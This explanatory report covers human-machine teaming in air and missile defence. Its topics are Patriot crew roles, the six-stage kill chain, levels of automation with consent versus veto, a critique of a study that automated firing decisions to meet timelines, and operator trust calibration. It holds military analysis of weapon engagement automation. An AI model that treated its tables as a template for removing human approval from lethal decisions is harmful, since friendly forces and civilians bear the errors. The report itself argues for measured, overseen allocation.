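# Human-machine teaming in air and missile defence: how crews and machines share the work from detection to firing

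## The stages of an air defence engagement and who does what

Air and missile defence protects people, forces and places against aircraft, drones, rockets and missiles. The U.S. Army (2020) defines it in its field manual as direct defensive action that destroys such threats or reduces their effect, and includes passive measures such as camouflage. The active part runs from detecting an object in the air to judging whether a shot at it succeeded. Crews share nearly all of this work with computers, an arrangement usually called human-machine teaming. Software performs some steps, people perform others, and a rule determines who can overrule whom.

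In *The Human Side of Automation*, an Army Research Laboratory primer, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) trace the arrangement to the change from guns to missiles. Gun crews found aircraft by eye and ear, fired at whatever threatened them and coordinated little with neighbouring crews. From the mid-1950s the threat was the long-range bomber, which defenders had to stop far from its target, and missiles were too expensive to fire in barrages. Defenders now had to pick the best-placed unit, fire one or two missiles at each bomber and avoid hitting friendly fighters chasing the same bombers. Computers took on part of the task of choosing units. The Missile Minder command system recommended which unit should engage which threat, and Patriot, the surface-to-air missile system that the Army fielded in the early 1980s, built such logic into the weapon system itself.

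Speed is the other reason for the computers. A Patriot officer quoted in White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats* says the time for a decision to fire can be as little as 30 seconds. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a systems engineering study from the Naval Postgraduate School, describes three representative engagements drawn from open-source threat data. The slowest lasted almost 59 minutes, the middle one just under ten minutes, and the fastest about 90 seconds from start to finish.

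### The people and the equipment

A Patriot battery runs its engagements from a truck-mounted shelter, the engagement control station. White describes a crew of three inside it: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. They assess each track (the system's running record of a detected object's position, motion and presumed identity) and work out whether they may engage it. According to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), an article on the enlisted jobs in a Patriot unit, the tactical control officer authorises fire and an enlisted fire control operator launches the missile. At battalion level, a tactical director and an assistant sit at two further consoles.

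The officer in the shelter often needs someone else's permission to fire. Under U.S. Army doctrine, the commander of the whole joint force holds engagement authority, the power to decide that a unit may fire, and can delegate it through area, regional and sector commanders to a battalion, a battery or even a single team. Identification authority, the power to assign an identity to an unknown contact, is delegated separately and normally stays with the highest headquarters able to manage the engagement. Army officers command the battery, but an area air defence commander, usually the head of the joint force's air component, controls its fire. An Army fire control officer sits beside whichever commander holds engagement authority, partly to help prevent fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

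The Army uses the term "kill chain" only for this line of commanders. More commonly, it means the sequence of steps from first detecting a target to judging the effect of an attack. That sequence does not always involve the whole line of commanders. Units that defend against rockets, mortar rounds and small drones at short range cannot wait for a request to travel up the line, so the rules of engagement assign the decision to the lowest level.

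The fire control crew in a unit has five functions. Fire control covers the overall air battle and the decisions to engage. Surveillance keeps the air picture clear, identification establishes who each aircraft belongs to, weapons control carries out engagement decisions, and information control manages the networks. One person may hold several of these functions. In light or moderate combat, the Army allows the same operator to do both identification and fire control, which requires one fewer operator but removes a colleague who might have questioned the identification before the shot.

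On the machine side, sensors, mostly radars, detect objects, and track-forming software joins successive detections into tracks. A decision aid is software that classifies, ranks or recommends for the crew, and weapon control carries out launch orders. One machine can fill several of these roles. The Patriot radar, for example, detects and tracks objects and also guides the missile. A network connects the components. In the system that Jones and colleagues designed, the decision aid reaches the sensors and launchers only through the network, so a network failure would cut it off from both.

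### One object, six stages

Suppose a radar picks up an unknown object heading towards a defended airfield. American targeting doctrine divides what follows into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air defence units use their own words for much the same steps. The Army's run from "surveil" and "detect" to "assess". Jones and colleagues split the six stages into 17 smaller functions.

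At the find stage, software usually checks the raw sensor data for anything that deserves attention. Detection, as the Army defines it, requires only an object of possible military interest that nobody has yet recognised. People influence what the software finds by choosing beforehand where to put the radars and which sector to watch.

To fix the object, the system collects more sensor data, locates the object, classifies it by type, such as cruise missile or helicopter, and confirms that the detection was real. Identification determines whether the object is friendly or hostile, which its type may not reveal because both sides may fly the same model of aircraft. The evidence includes height, heading, compliance with agreed airspace rules and the response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. An aircraft that does not answer may still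 be friendly, since its transponder can fail. Software can gather and compare this evidence, but a commander with identification authority applies the written criteria for calling something hostile. Short-range units commonly hold that authority themselves. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because of their distinctive flight paths, so the Army bases the rules for engaging them on trajectory.

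Identification continues into the track stage. The software keeps updating the object's position and motion, while the crew or the commander above it must decide whether the track is still a valid target and whether friendly forces are too close. In the design by Jones and colleagues, the decision aid queries friendly units for their location and status at this stage. A battery gets much of its information from outside. The officer quoted by White said her crew relied heavily on higher headquarters, both to learn what was a threat and to avoid engaging friendly aircraft or spurious tracks. A crew in a closed shelter sees symbols on a display and not the sky, so an error in forming or labelling a track carries through to every later stage.

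The target stage combines two calculations. Threat evaluation estimates what the object is heading for, where it will strike and when. Weapons assignment pairs it with a suitable unit, launcher or missile, and with a sensor if the missile needs one. Decision aids are well suited to this work because they can rank the threats and offer one or more responses. Whoever holds engagement authority chooses the response, but may have delegated that choice to the battery. The Army warns in its manual that, even with these aids, commanders and operators must quickly understand a large volume and variety of information.

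Engaging starts with the order to fire. In the manual arrangement, the tactical control officer gives the order and the operator launches the interceptor. In Patriot's automatic mode, the system launches it without input from either. The stage ends when the interceptor hits, misses or detonates near the object.

The next stage is to judge from sensor data whether the threat is gone or needs another shot, if time and ammunition allow. In the Army's description of firing once, looking and firing again, the operator, the gunner or the system can make that judgement. A second shot returns the sequence to an earlier stage, with less time than before.

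### How much the machine decides

A reader learns very little from being told that a battery is "automated", because sensing may need no human while firing needs two. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It uses a ten-step scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank published the first version of the scale in 1978. Hawley and colleagues describe the steps in words, summarised below.

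| Level | What the machine does | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole task |
| 2 | Lists every option | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or rejecting it, then acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approval |
| 6 | Carries it out once a set time has passed | A veto within that time |
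| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Learning what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own logic calls for it | Reading any report that comes |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can have its own level of automation. In a Patriot battery's semi-automatic mode, for example, the radar detects and tracks targets automatically, but a launch requires human action. Jones and colleagues cite a later rule by Save, Feuerberg and Avia (2012) that a level always describes a particular function and that no system has one overall level. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected, so the level numbers are best treated as labels,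 not measurements.

Even a small step on the scale can change operators' work. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan compared two displays for matching missiles to missions. One gave operators detailed data with light filtering (level 2). The other used a search algorithm to narrow the options and showed the result graphically (level 3). In preliminary trials, military users generally found the first too much work but felt that the second hid detail they needed to understand the problem.

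In air defence the most important step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the machine acts only after a human approves, an arrangement called consent. At level 6 the human has a veto, so the machine acts unless someone stops it in time. The display and the recommendation may be identical at both levels, but the outcome differs when the operator does nothing. If the operator is confused or busy with another track, a system that needs consent does not fire and may let a real attacker through, while a system under veto fires, possibly at a friendly aircraft.

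Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which Cummings and colleagues describe as consent, and an automatic mode, which they describe as a veto, with roughly 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They consider that too short for an operator to recognise a false target or to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. They also say that crews typically leave the system in automatic mode, and they connect the friendly fire incidents of the 2003 Iraq war with problems in that mode. Hawley and colleagues attribute the incidents to misclassified tracks, and report that in both Gulf wars Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. The two explanations are compatible, because 15 seconds gives an operator very little chance to catch an identification error made several stages earlier.

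### The operator as supervisor

An operator who watches an automatic engagement, unlike one who aims a gun, exercises supervisory control, which means monitoring and correcting an automated process instead of performing it. Cummings and colleagues stress that the operator's contact with the process is intermittent, with commands sent now and then and feedback received through a computer. Hawley and colleagues sort the known difficulties into two groups: supervisors lose situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what is out there, what it means and what it will do next, and their manual skills decay from lack of use. Both losses matter most when the machine is wrong and the crew has to take over.

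How closely a supervisor watches the machine depends partly on trust, which is an operator's willingness to depend on the machine under risk. Reliance is the observable act of depending on it, with or without trust. Cummings and colleagues quote a 2003 Army assessment that soldiers were "100% reliant on Patriot weapon system", which describes the soldiers' conduct and circumstances rather than their trust. A crew with no other source of information may rely completely on a system it doubts, and a crew that trusts the system may still check it if there is time. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the conditions at hand, so it should differ between, for example, a ballistic missile on a clear trajectory and an aircraft whose transponder is silent.

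### Written rules, learned models and what units have

Missile Minder's recommendations and Patriot's engagement logic come from the older, rule-based kind of software, in which engineers specify in advance what the computer tests for and how it responds to the result. In machine learning, a program derives its own way of sorting cases from data. The difference matters for oversight because, after an accident, investigators can in principle find the rule that produced the wrong assessment of a track and ask who wrote it, whereas a learned classifier usually has no such rule to inspect. Confidence in a learned classifier depends on how it performed in tests and how closely those tests resembled real conditions. Rules, however, fail in situations their writers did not foresee. Cummings and colleagues list such brittleness among the risks of setting the level of any automation too high.

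Military publications often discuss both kinds together as AI, and cover fielded equipment alongside proposals. Crews have used Patriot's automation in combat since the 1991 Gulf War, whereas the decision aid of Jones and colleagues is a concept. Jones and colleagues surveyed techniques from expert systems to machine learning and simulated their design against one threat at a time, assuming that its sensors would detect everything within range. They also describe earlier programmes that had little success. BETA, which automatically processed data from ground sensors, performed poorly and ended around 1980, and an Army decision aid proved unusable because of its size and the limits of its network.

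The Army's Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS) was still in development when the U.S. Army issued its manual in December 2020. It was meant to connect sensors, launchers and command posts that had worked through separate interfaces, and to give commanders common tools for planning a defence and managing engagements. As described, it does not require machine learning. What a battery operates in 2026 may differ, so anyone judging how work is divided between a particular crew and its machines needs the current software version and a list of the functions it automates, with the level of automation for each.

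## How to divide the work: a worked allocation of 17 functions

Designers once divided work between people and machines by asking which did each task better. In 1951 Fitts published an influential list of what each did better. Hollnagel objected in 1999 that a machine cannot simply be substituted for a person, because automating a task changes the work that remains for the person. Parasuraman and colleagues instead proposed that a designer pick a level of automation for one function and ask how it would affect the operator's workload, situational awareness and skills. The designer then asks how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would cause.

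Jones and colleagues applied the last part of that sequence to air defence. They listed 17 functions, rated the likelihood and consequence of a machine error in each, converted the ratings into levels of automation, and then checked whether the total time was short enough. They published a rating and a reason for every function, so a reader can repeat the procedure line by line and see where it fails.

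### Rating the functions

The team scored each function from 1 to 5 on two scales: how likely the machine was to get it wrong, and how serious the result would be. A grid from NASA's risk management guidelines converts each pair of scores into one risk value, up to a maximum of 25. A likelihood of 1 and a consequence of 4 give a value of 8, while 2 and 2 give 7, so a rare, serious error ranks slightly above a more frequent, milder one. Multiplying the scores would give 4 in both cases.

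Functions with a value below 6 went to level 10, where the machine decides and acts alone. Those with values from 6 to 11 went to level 7, those from 12 to 19 to level 5, and those above 19 to level 3.

| Stage | Function | Likelihood, consequence | Risk value | Level | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Collect data | 1, 1 | 1 | 10 | Little or no risk to the user |
| Find | Make initial detection | 2, 1 | 2 | 10 | Later functions limit the harm of a false detection |
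| Find | Identify emerging target | 1, 2 | 3 | 10 | Later functions reduce the risk further |
| Fix | Request further information | 1, 1 | 1 | 10 | Only asks the sensors for more data |
| Fix | Classify target | 1, 4 | 8 | 7 | A wrong type could have serious consequences |
| Fix | Locate target | 1, 4 | 8 | 7 | A wrong position could be catastrophic |
| Fix | Validate detection | 2, 3 | 11 | 7 | Settles whether the object is a threat |
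| Track | Update track | 1, 3 | 5 | 10 | The object has already passed earlier checks |
| Track | Validate target | 1, 4 | 8 | 7 | Many later functions depend on it |
| Track | Assess friendly positions | 3, 5 | 21 | 3 | An error could be catastrophic for friendly forces |
| Target | Nominate options | 1, 3 | 5 | 10 | Proposes options without carrying them out |
| Target | Prioritise target | 2, 4 | 14 | 5 | The operator should confirm the ranking |
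| Target | Select attack option | 4, 4 | 22 | 3 | The operator should choose among the options |
| Engage | Issue orders | 1, 3 | 5 | 10 | The operator has already chosen the attack |
| Engage | Attack target | 3, 3 | 15 | 5 | The operator should know the plan and order the attack |
| Assess | Assess target status | 2, 2 | 7 | 7 | The assessment causes no action by itself |
| Assess | Authorise re-attack | 3, 4 | 19 | 5 | The operator should select the attack again |

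In this allocation, the machine gathers and passes on information by itself. It identifies and locates the object and informs the operator. It needs consent to rank targets, to fire and to fire again. People choose the form of attack and judge whether friendly forces are too close, and the machine only narrows the options. The team gave firing a lower risk value than choosing the attack, apparently because it saw firing as carrying out a choice already made.

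The scores are the judgement of four people, who had no error records to draw on because the system did not exist. A small change in a score can move a function to another level. If the likelihood of misclassification were scored 2 instead of 1, the risk value would rise from 8 to 14 and the level would drop from 7 to 5, so a person would have to approve the machine's classification. The score of 1 is open to doubt because Hawley and colleagues traced the friendly fire incidents of 2003 to misclassified tracks.

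The published table contains two inconsistencies. For prioritising a target, the rating column gives a consequence of 4 but the written reason gives 3, which would move the function from level 5 to level 7. For issuing orders, the level column gives 10 but the written reason gives 7. The difference matters because only level 7 guarantees that the operator learns that an order has gone out.

### Checking the total time

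However the work is divided, the crew must finish before the missile arrives, so Jones and colleagues assigned a duration to each level. A function takes 3.43 minutes at level 1, 0.86 minutes at level 7 and 0.09 minutes, or about five seconds, at level 10. They assumed that durations change little between levels 1 and 3, fall in a straight line from level 3 to level 8, and then change little again.

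They tested the allocation against a missile that arrives 9.72 minutes after detection. The durations for levels 3 and 5 can only be estimated from the shape of the curve. Level 3 should take slightly less than 3.43 minutes, perhaps 3.3, and level 5 should fall halfway between the level 3 duration and the 0.86 minutes for level 7.

| Level | Number of functions | Minutes per function | Total minutes |
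|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.86 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3 | about 2.1 (estimate) | about 6.3 |
| 3 | 2 | about 3.3 (estimate) | about 6.6 |
| All | 17 | | about 17.8 (estimate) |

That is nearly twice the time available. The simulation runs classifying in parallel with locating, and validating the target in parallel with assessing friendly positions. Allowing for this overlap brings the estimate down to about 16 minutes. The five functions at levels 3 and 5 together take almost 13 minutes, so the allocation would miss the deadline even if the other 12 functions took no time. A designer can discover this by adding up the times before building any simulation.

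The team simulated 1,000 engagements, varying durations by up to 10% in either direction. The defence failed every time, with the missile striking during the selection of an attack option. This fits the estimate, in which that function starts after about 7.7 minutes and ends after about 11.

The team then raised the levels of six functions: assessing friendly positions, prioritising the target, selecting an attack option, attacking, assessing the target's status and authorising a re-attack. With these changes, all 1,000 runs succeeded, in an average of 8.08 minutes. In another case, a Navy radar detected a missile of the same speed only 310 km away, which left 1.51 minutes. With all 17 functions set to level 10, 835 of 1,000 runs succeeded. In the slowest case, with 58.65 minutes available, a crew doing everything by hand (level 1) succeeded every time.

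### What happened to the approvals

The six functions began at levels 3 to 7 and ended at levels 6 to 10. A person had made or approved the decision in five of them, but in none of the other 11, which were already at level 7 or 10. In the version that succeeded, therefore, no function needed an operator's consent, and an operator could at most veto a decision.

The team might have been able to keep one human approval. If the order to fire had moved from level 5 to level 7, returning it to level 5 would add about 1.2 minutes on the estimated curve. The average engagement would then take about 9.3 minutes, within the 9.72 available, though with so thin a margin some runs would probably fail. Jones and colleagues did not report such a run, but it is the obvious next test because it would use the spare time for the decision where human approval matters most.

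Raising the six levels also weakened the case for other ratings. The team had given issuing orders a low risk value because an operator would already have selected the attack, but an operator no longer made that selection. It had rated the harm from a false detection as low because later functions would provide further checks, but those checks now ran without anyone's approval. The functions that rely on these checks needed new ratings, but the team kept the old ones. Rating functions separately tends to miss such dependencies, which is one reason to add a hazard analysis of how errors combine.

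Besides automating more, a crew that fails the time check could do some of the work before a threat appears, for instance by continuously updating the positions of friendly forces. If that cut the assessment of friendly positions to 0.86 minutes, the time taken by the validation that runs in parallel, the crew would save about 2.4 minutes, based on the estimated figures. Earlier detection would also allow more time for every function.

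The level of automation can also change during an engagement. Jones and colleagues describe a ship under attack by several missiles, where the decision aid could engage as a last resort if the operator had not acted by predefined points. The aid needs the operator's consent at first but can later fire unless the operator vetoes it, so the value of this arrangement depends on whether the operator still has time to veto.

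### What the simulations can and cannot show

Nobody timed a crew or a machine for these simulations. The team calculated the "human" duration by dividing the 58.65 minutes available in the slowest case by 17, which gives 3.45 minutes, close to the 3.43 used for the curve. The level 10 duration is 1.51 minutes divided by 17, or about five seconds. Durations calculated this way necessarily add up to roughly the time available, so the manual crew's perfect record results from the calculation and is not evidence of how fast people work. The 83.5% success rate also doesn't show that software could perform each function in five seconds. That rate depends mainly on the 10% variation, the small delays the team added for the network and weapons, and the time gained by running some functions in parallel.

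Jones and colleagues also report that in the 1.51-minute case the defence succeeds only if automation saves more than about 97% of the time. But this is just the difference between the two cases, since 1.51 minutes is about 97.4% less than 58.65 minutes. They also found that the functions in the find and fix stages had the greatest influence on total time, and concluded that these were the main candidates for automation. But every function had the same duration in that test, and these two stages contain seven of the 17 functions, so as the largest group they were bound to have the most influence.

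Whether there is time for human approval depends heavily on how long people are assumed to take. The curve implies about two minutes for an approval, four times the 30 seconds that a Patriot crew may have for a decision to fire. Suppose instead that an approval takes 30 seconds and a choice between a few options takes one minute. The original risk-based allocation would then need about 8.4 minutes, even with no functions running in parallel, and would finish before the missile arrived with every approval kept. These figures are illustrative, but they are no more arbitrary than the ones in the study. Anyone who proposes removing a human decision for lack of time should first measure how long trained crews take to make it.

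The figure of 9.72 minutes is also in doubt. The team started the clock when the missile came within the radar's range of 4,828 km, or at launch if the missile's own range was shorter. With the printed missile range of 12,000 km and speed of 205.8 km per minute, this gives 23.5 minutes. A missile range of 2,000 km gives 9.72 minutes, so the printed range is probably a typing error. If the printed range were correct, the original allocation would have succeeded with several minutes to spare, and the team would have had no reason to raise any levels.

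Other assumptions made the defence look better than it would be. Besides perfect detection and a single threat, the team assumed that every shot would destroy its target, that the missile would fly in a straight line at constant speed, and that the weapon would engage within one second of receiving its orders, with no allowance for the interceptor's flight time. A real crew may have to divide its time among several tracks.

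The most serious omission is machine error. Raising a function's level of automation in the simulation only makes it faster. The risk ratings, which were the reason for keeping people involved, do not affect the outcome, so more automation will always produce better results in the simulation. A fair comparison would give the machine a realistic error rate, and the crew one too, since tired or overloaded people also misjudge tracks. It would also count the friendly aircraft shot at as well as the attackers that got through.

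Jones and colleagues recognised many of these limits. They called for measured human decision times, a separate time curve for each function, risk ratings from users, and simulations with several threats. They also warned that some threats may require a level of automation that carries more risk than doctrine allows.

The success rates are therefore poor evidence for any particular level of automation, but the procedure is still useful to someone with better data. It produces a written reason for each level that others can challenge. When the time check fails, the procedure also shows which human decisions conflict with the deadline. The people responsible for the system can then decide openly whether to accept more machine risk, find more time or leave certain threats to another unit.

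### Adding evidence to the ratings

Recent frameworks for AI outside defence follow similar steps. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) also matches the degree of oversight to the degree of risk. At the highest risk, particularly where lives are at stake, people keep the main authority and the system only supports them. At medium to medium-high risk, a person approves the system's output before anything happens, and at low to medium risk, the system acts under continuous supervision. The allocation that defeated the ten-minute missile would break these rules because it took the decision away from people in the two functions the team had rated high risk.

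The likelihood score is the weakest part of the 2020 procedure, because it relies on a guess about how often a machine will fail. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, instead uses the system's record on the specific type of task, along with how clearly the task is defined, how easily someone can verify the result and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Software that has never done the task counts as unproven, whatever its general abilities, and can gain more autonomy only through evidence gathered at lower levels. When an error would have serious consequences, *HAIF* classes unproven software as "AI-restricted" and limits even a mature system with a well-defined, easily verified task to the second of four tiers of autonomy.

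Applying *HAIF* to the 17 functions would change the treatment of classification most. The 2020 team started it at level 7 because they assumed a likelihood of 1. Under *HAIF*, the software would first have to build a record on this task while people kept more control. Ease of verification also helps to separate functions with similar risk values. For example, an operator may be able to check an object's position against a second sensor, but will find it much harder to confirm within seconds that a proposed attack is the best one available.

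A level of automation also says little about whether the crew can notice and correct a mistake. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) scores these abilities separately. Decision authority scores 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides. Two further scores between 0 and 1 rise as it becomes harder to override the system and slower to detect a failure. The overall degree of automation is the highest of the three:

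A = max(A_decision, A_override, A_detection)

In the assessment of friendly positions, a human makes the decision and the first score is 0. Suppose that overriding the machine is easy (0.2), but the crew would usually discover a wrong position only after firing (0.9). The three scores average about 0.37, which suggests a largely human function, but the maximum of 0.9 better reflects how much the crew depends on the machine's data. The formula is deliberately pessimistic in using the maximum, because a single weak point can be enough to let harm through. With this formula, a designer would not treat level 3 as safe merely because a person presses the button.

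*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the ten-step scale to work on remotely operated undersea equipment. ARC classifies AI agents on a five-level scale according to the role left to the user. At the first level, the user directs every action. Further up, the agent leads and consults the user, and at the fourth level it asks for approval only in specified risky situations. An air defence designer could use the fourth level to automate most of an engagement and require the operator's consent only to fire.

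### Matching the software to the function

A function's level of automation does not determine what kind of software should perform it. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, Naval Postgraduate School, December 2021) addresses that question. It builds on the 2020 study but divides a naval kill chain into 28 functions and compares eight AI methods for each.

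They asked what type of output each function requires (a number, a category, a grouping of similar data or a set of rules), what kind of learning the available data would allow, how far the user needs to understand how the software reached its result, and how many input variables there are. For each of these four questions, a method scored +1 if it suited the function well, 0 if it was usable but not ideal and -1 if it was unsuitable. They chose the method with the highest total.

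The journal version, *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, which Johnson, Green and colleagues published in March 2023, works through the function of confirming that a weapon has hit. Clustering, which sorts data into groups with similar features, scored the maximum of 4. Neural networks scored -1, partly because users cannot easily see how they reach a result. Across all 28 functions, only four methods came first or tied for first:

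- Clustering suited initial detection, maintaining a track and confirming impact.
- Association, which finds if-then rules in data, suited validating a target and checking the rules of engagement.
- Logistic regression, which estimates the probability that something belongs to a category, tied with association for classifying a target and selecting an attack option.
- Linear regression, which predicts a quantity, suited ranking targets and calculating the time available.

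All four are relatively simple statistical techniques whose workings a user can inspect, which suits a crew that has to judge a recommendation quickly. But the result partly reflects the scoring method. Johnson and colleagues say they applied the criteria subjectively, and they ranked the methods without comparing their accuracy on air defence data. The four questions also have equal weight, so a method could fail a requirement for explanation that the team had marked as mandatory and still win with good scores on the other three. In a real selection, failing a mandatory requirement should rule a method out.

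Burns and colleagues had set out to consider the quality of decisions as well as their speed, but the 2020 simulations measured only speed. They pointed out that a good decision can have a bad outcome, so assessors should consider what the decision-maker knew at the time. The four questions also leave out decision quality, because they cover only how well a technique fits a task. The map does not show who should decide. It pairs attacking a target with linear regression, but this does not mean that a regression model should be allowed to open fire. Johnson and colleagues leave the level of automation to the engineering design and note that riskier functions often require a human. They add that assigning a separate method to each function assumes a particular design for the whole system.

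The two studies are most useful together for checking the list of functions, the first step of the procedure. Johnson and colleagues stress that functions overlap and recur, and that their duration, risk and uncertainty depend on the situation. A single level of automation for classification may therefore be too high for aircraft even if it is right for ballistic missiles, so each type of threat needs its own rating.

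Unlike the 2020 study, the longer list also separates identifying an object from classifying it and has an entry for verifying the rules of engagement. Jones and colleagues had no separate function for deciding whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Their "identify emerging target" function covers detections that begin to form a pattern or suggest hostile intent, and they gave it a low risk value and level 10. Anyone adapting their table for a real battery would need to add identification and the rules of engagement before rating the functions, because those checks protect friendly and civilian aircraft.

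## What operator trust is and how it changes with the task

An approval step protects friendly aircraft only if the operator is prepared to refuse. Approving every recommendation adds delay without adding safety, and rejecting good recommendations lets attackers through. Whether an operator approves or refuses depends partly on how much they trust the machine.

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is the most influential account of operator trust. It defines trust in terms of uncertainty and vulnerability, and *Trustable AI*, a CIMSEC article on naval intelligence, adopts both ideas. An air defence crew faces both because it may die or kill people on its own side if the machine mislabels an aircraft.

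### What shapes a crew's trust

In *Strategy to Improve the Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Peh argues that researchers should not study the operator and the decision aid in isolation. In Peh's account, the external environment considerably affects trust. This environment includes the weather, the terrain, electromagnetic conditions and the military organisation with its culture. Within it, the attributes of the operator and of the aid each influence trust independently, and trust also depends on how the two interact.

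A crew may stop following the aid's classifications for several reasons. Jamming may have spoiled the data reaching the aid, or the operator may have learned on an older version and expect different behaviour. The aid may also be poor at recognising helicopters, or may revise its advice too often for anyone to keep up. Better classification software would solve only the helicopter problem. Peh therefore proposes a strategy that covers how operators perceive the aid, how trustworthy the aid is and how the two work together, with measures ranging from doctrine and training to equipment and policy.

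*Trust in AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, likewise argues that good data and interpretable software are not enough to secure trust, and that command structures, culture and leadership also have to change. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) identifies the lack of research on such organisational and social factors as one of two issues holding the field back. The other is a narrow definition of trust, which limits studies to single acts of reliance and leaves out how trust develops over many interactions.

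Peh also lists three "non-conventional" threats beside the conventional ones, which run from a single missile to hypersonic weapons:

- The aid gives advice that conflicts with the crew's concept of operations or its tactics and procedures.
- The crew trusts the aid too little and underuses it.
- The crew trusts the aid too much and relies on it when it should not.

When an aid's advice conflicts with procedure, the crew cannot tell from the conflict alone which is wrong. The aid may have used evidence that the procedure leaves out, or it may lack something that the procedure's writers took for granted. A crew with 30 seconds cannot investigate, so commanders need to decide beforehand which the crew should follow.

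Too little trust can be dangerous even when the software works, because the crew may ignore an accurate warning. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) built their hazard analysis of a ballistic missile defence scenario around a "trust deficit" among the people using the aid.

Both theses were part of a project that Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*. The researchers drew on published literature, workshops and discussions with specialists. These methods can identify possible causes but not how much each contributes, so Peh's framework is most useful as a checklist. On the project's poster, Johnson, Miller and colleagues also list misunderstanding a recommendation separately from trusting it too much or too little, and an operator whose trust is sensible can still misread the screen.

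### Trust that matches the machine

Lee and See judged trust by how well it matches the machine's capability, rather than assuming that more trust is better. Their graph, which *Enhancing Trust in Human AI Collaboration* (2025) reproduces, plots the operator's trust against the machine's capability. On the diagonal, trust matches capability and is calibrated. Above it, operators trust the machine beyond its abilities and misuse it. Below it, they distrust a capable machine and leave it unused. Peh adopts the same standard for air defence.

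Two further ideas in Lee and See's account, resolution and specificity, explain why a single trust score for a whole battery gives so little information. Resolution is how finely an operator's trust responds to differences in the machine's capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular component, or to the machine's condition at a particular moment.

For example, suppose that software correctly classifies 99% of ballistic missiles but only 70% of aircraft with silent transponders, and that a crew sees equal numbers of each. A crew that expects the software to be right about 85% of the time for both has judged the average almost perfectly. But its trust has poor resolution, so it will waste seconds checking missiles and accept too many wrong labels on aircraft. If the crew also relies on the software just as much when jamming degrades one radar, its trust lacks specificity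 over time.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine: its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A crew might have good evidence that software performs well against ballistic missiles, then use it against aircraft even though its engineers wrote it for a different purpose. RUSI similarly argues that military users need sufficient trust in a model's inputs and process as well as its outputs.

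Experience can correct trust that is too high or too low. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people raise their estimate of a machine's reliability when they see it succeed and lower it when they see it fail. Crews can go a long time without such feedback, because a battery faces few real attacks in peacetime, and a crew that holds fire may never find out what an aircraft was if it flies away.

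### Why operators use machines they distrust

Trust is one influence on reliance among several. An older model of delegation, which *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* also describes, compares trust in the machine with confidence in oneself. In its simplest form:

rely on the machine if T > C

Here T is the operator's trust in the machine for this task, and C is the operator's confidence in doing it unaided. The operator relies on the machine when T is higher than C. An operator who gives the machine a 60% chance of classifying a track correctly, and herself 40%, will therefore rely on it even though she doesn't trust it much. If she gives the machine 90% and herself 95%, she won't rely on it, despite her high trust. In a closed shelter, C can be very low for identification, even among experienced operators.

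The model leaves out the effort of working without the machine. In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Daly (2002) varied participants' trust in the automation and their task load in a simulated command and control setting. People who trusted the automation more also used it more, as earlier research had found, but the results suggested that high task load weakened this connection. Daly also cites 1996 work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people used automation more as verifying unreliable information became more demanding, regardless of how reliable that information was.

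The experiment is old, and in its scenario an adversary might have tampered with the data. A study of aviators by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, supports the same conclusion. The laboratory measured trait trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation, and state trust, which concerns the automation at hand. Trait trust predicted state trust, though the result was barely significant (p = .047). Neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation (all p > .48). Higher mental workload increased compliance, meaning that the aviators followed the automation more (p < .001).

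Daly found that trust affects use, and a result of p > .48 does not rule out such an effect. The two findings are easier to reconcile if trust matters most when operators have the time and the means to choose whether to use the aid. If so, an air defence crew's heavy use of a decision aid during a saturated exercise is poor evidence that the crew trusts the aid, and even weaker evidence that the aid deserves trust.

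### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people about it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes an established questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, which divides trust into a system's perceived reliability, technical competence and understandability, along with faith in it and personal attachment to it. General questionnaires like this one may miss aspects of trust that are specific to weapons, and a US Army laboratory has tried to write a better one.

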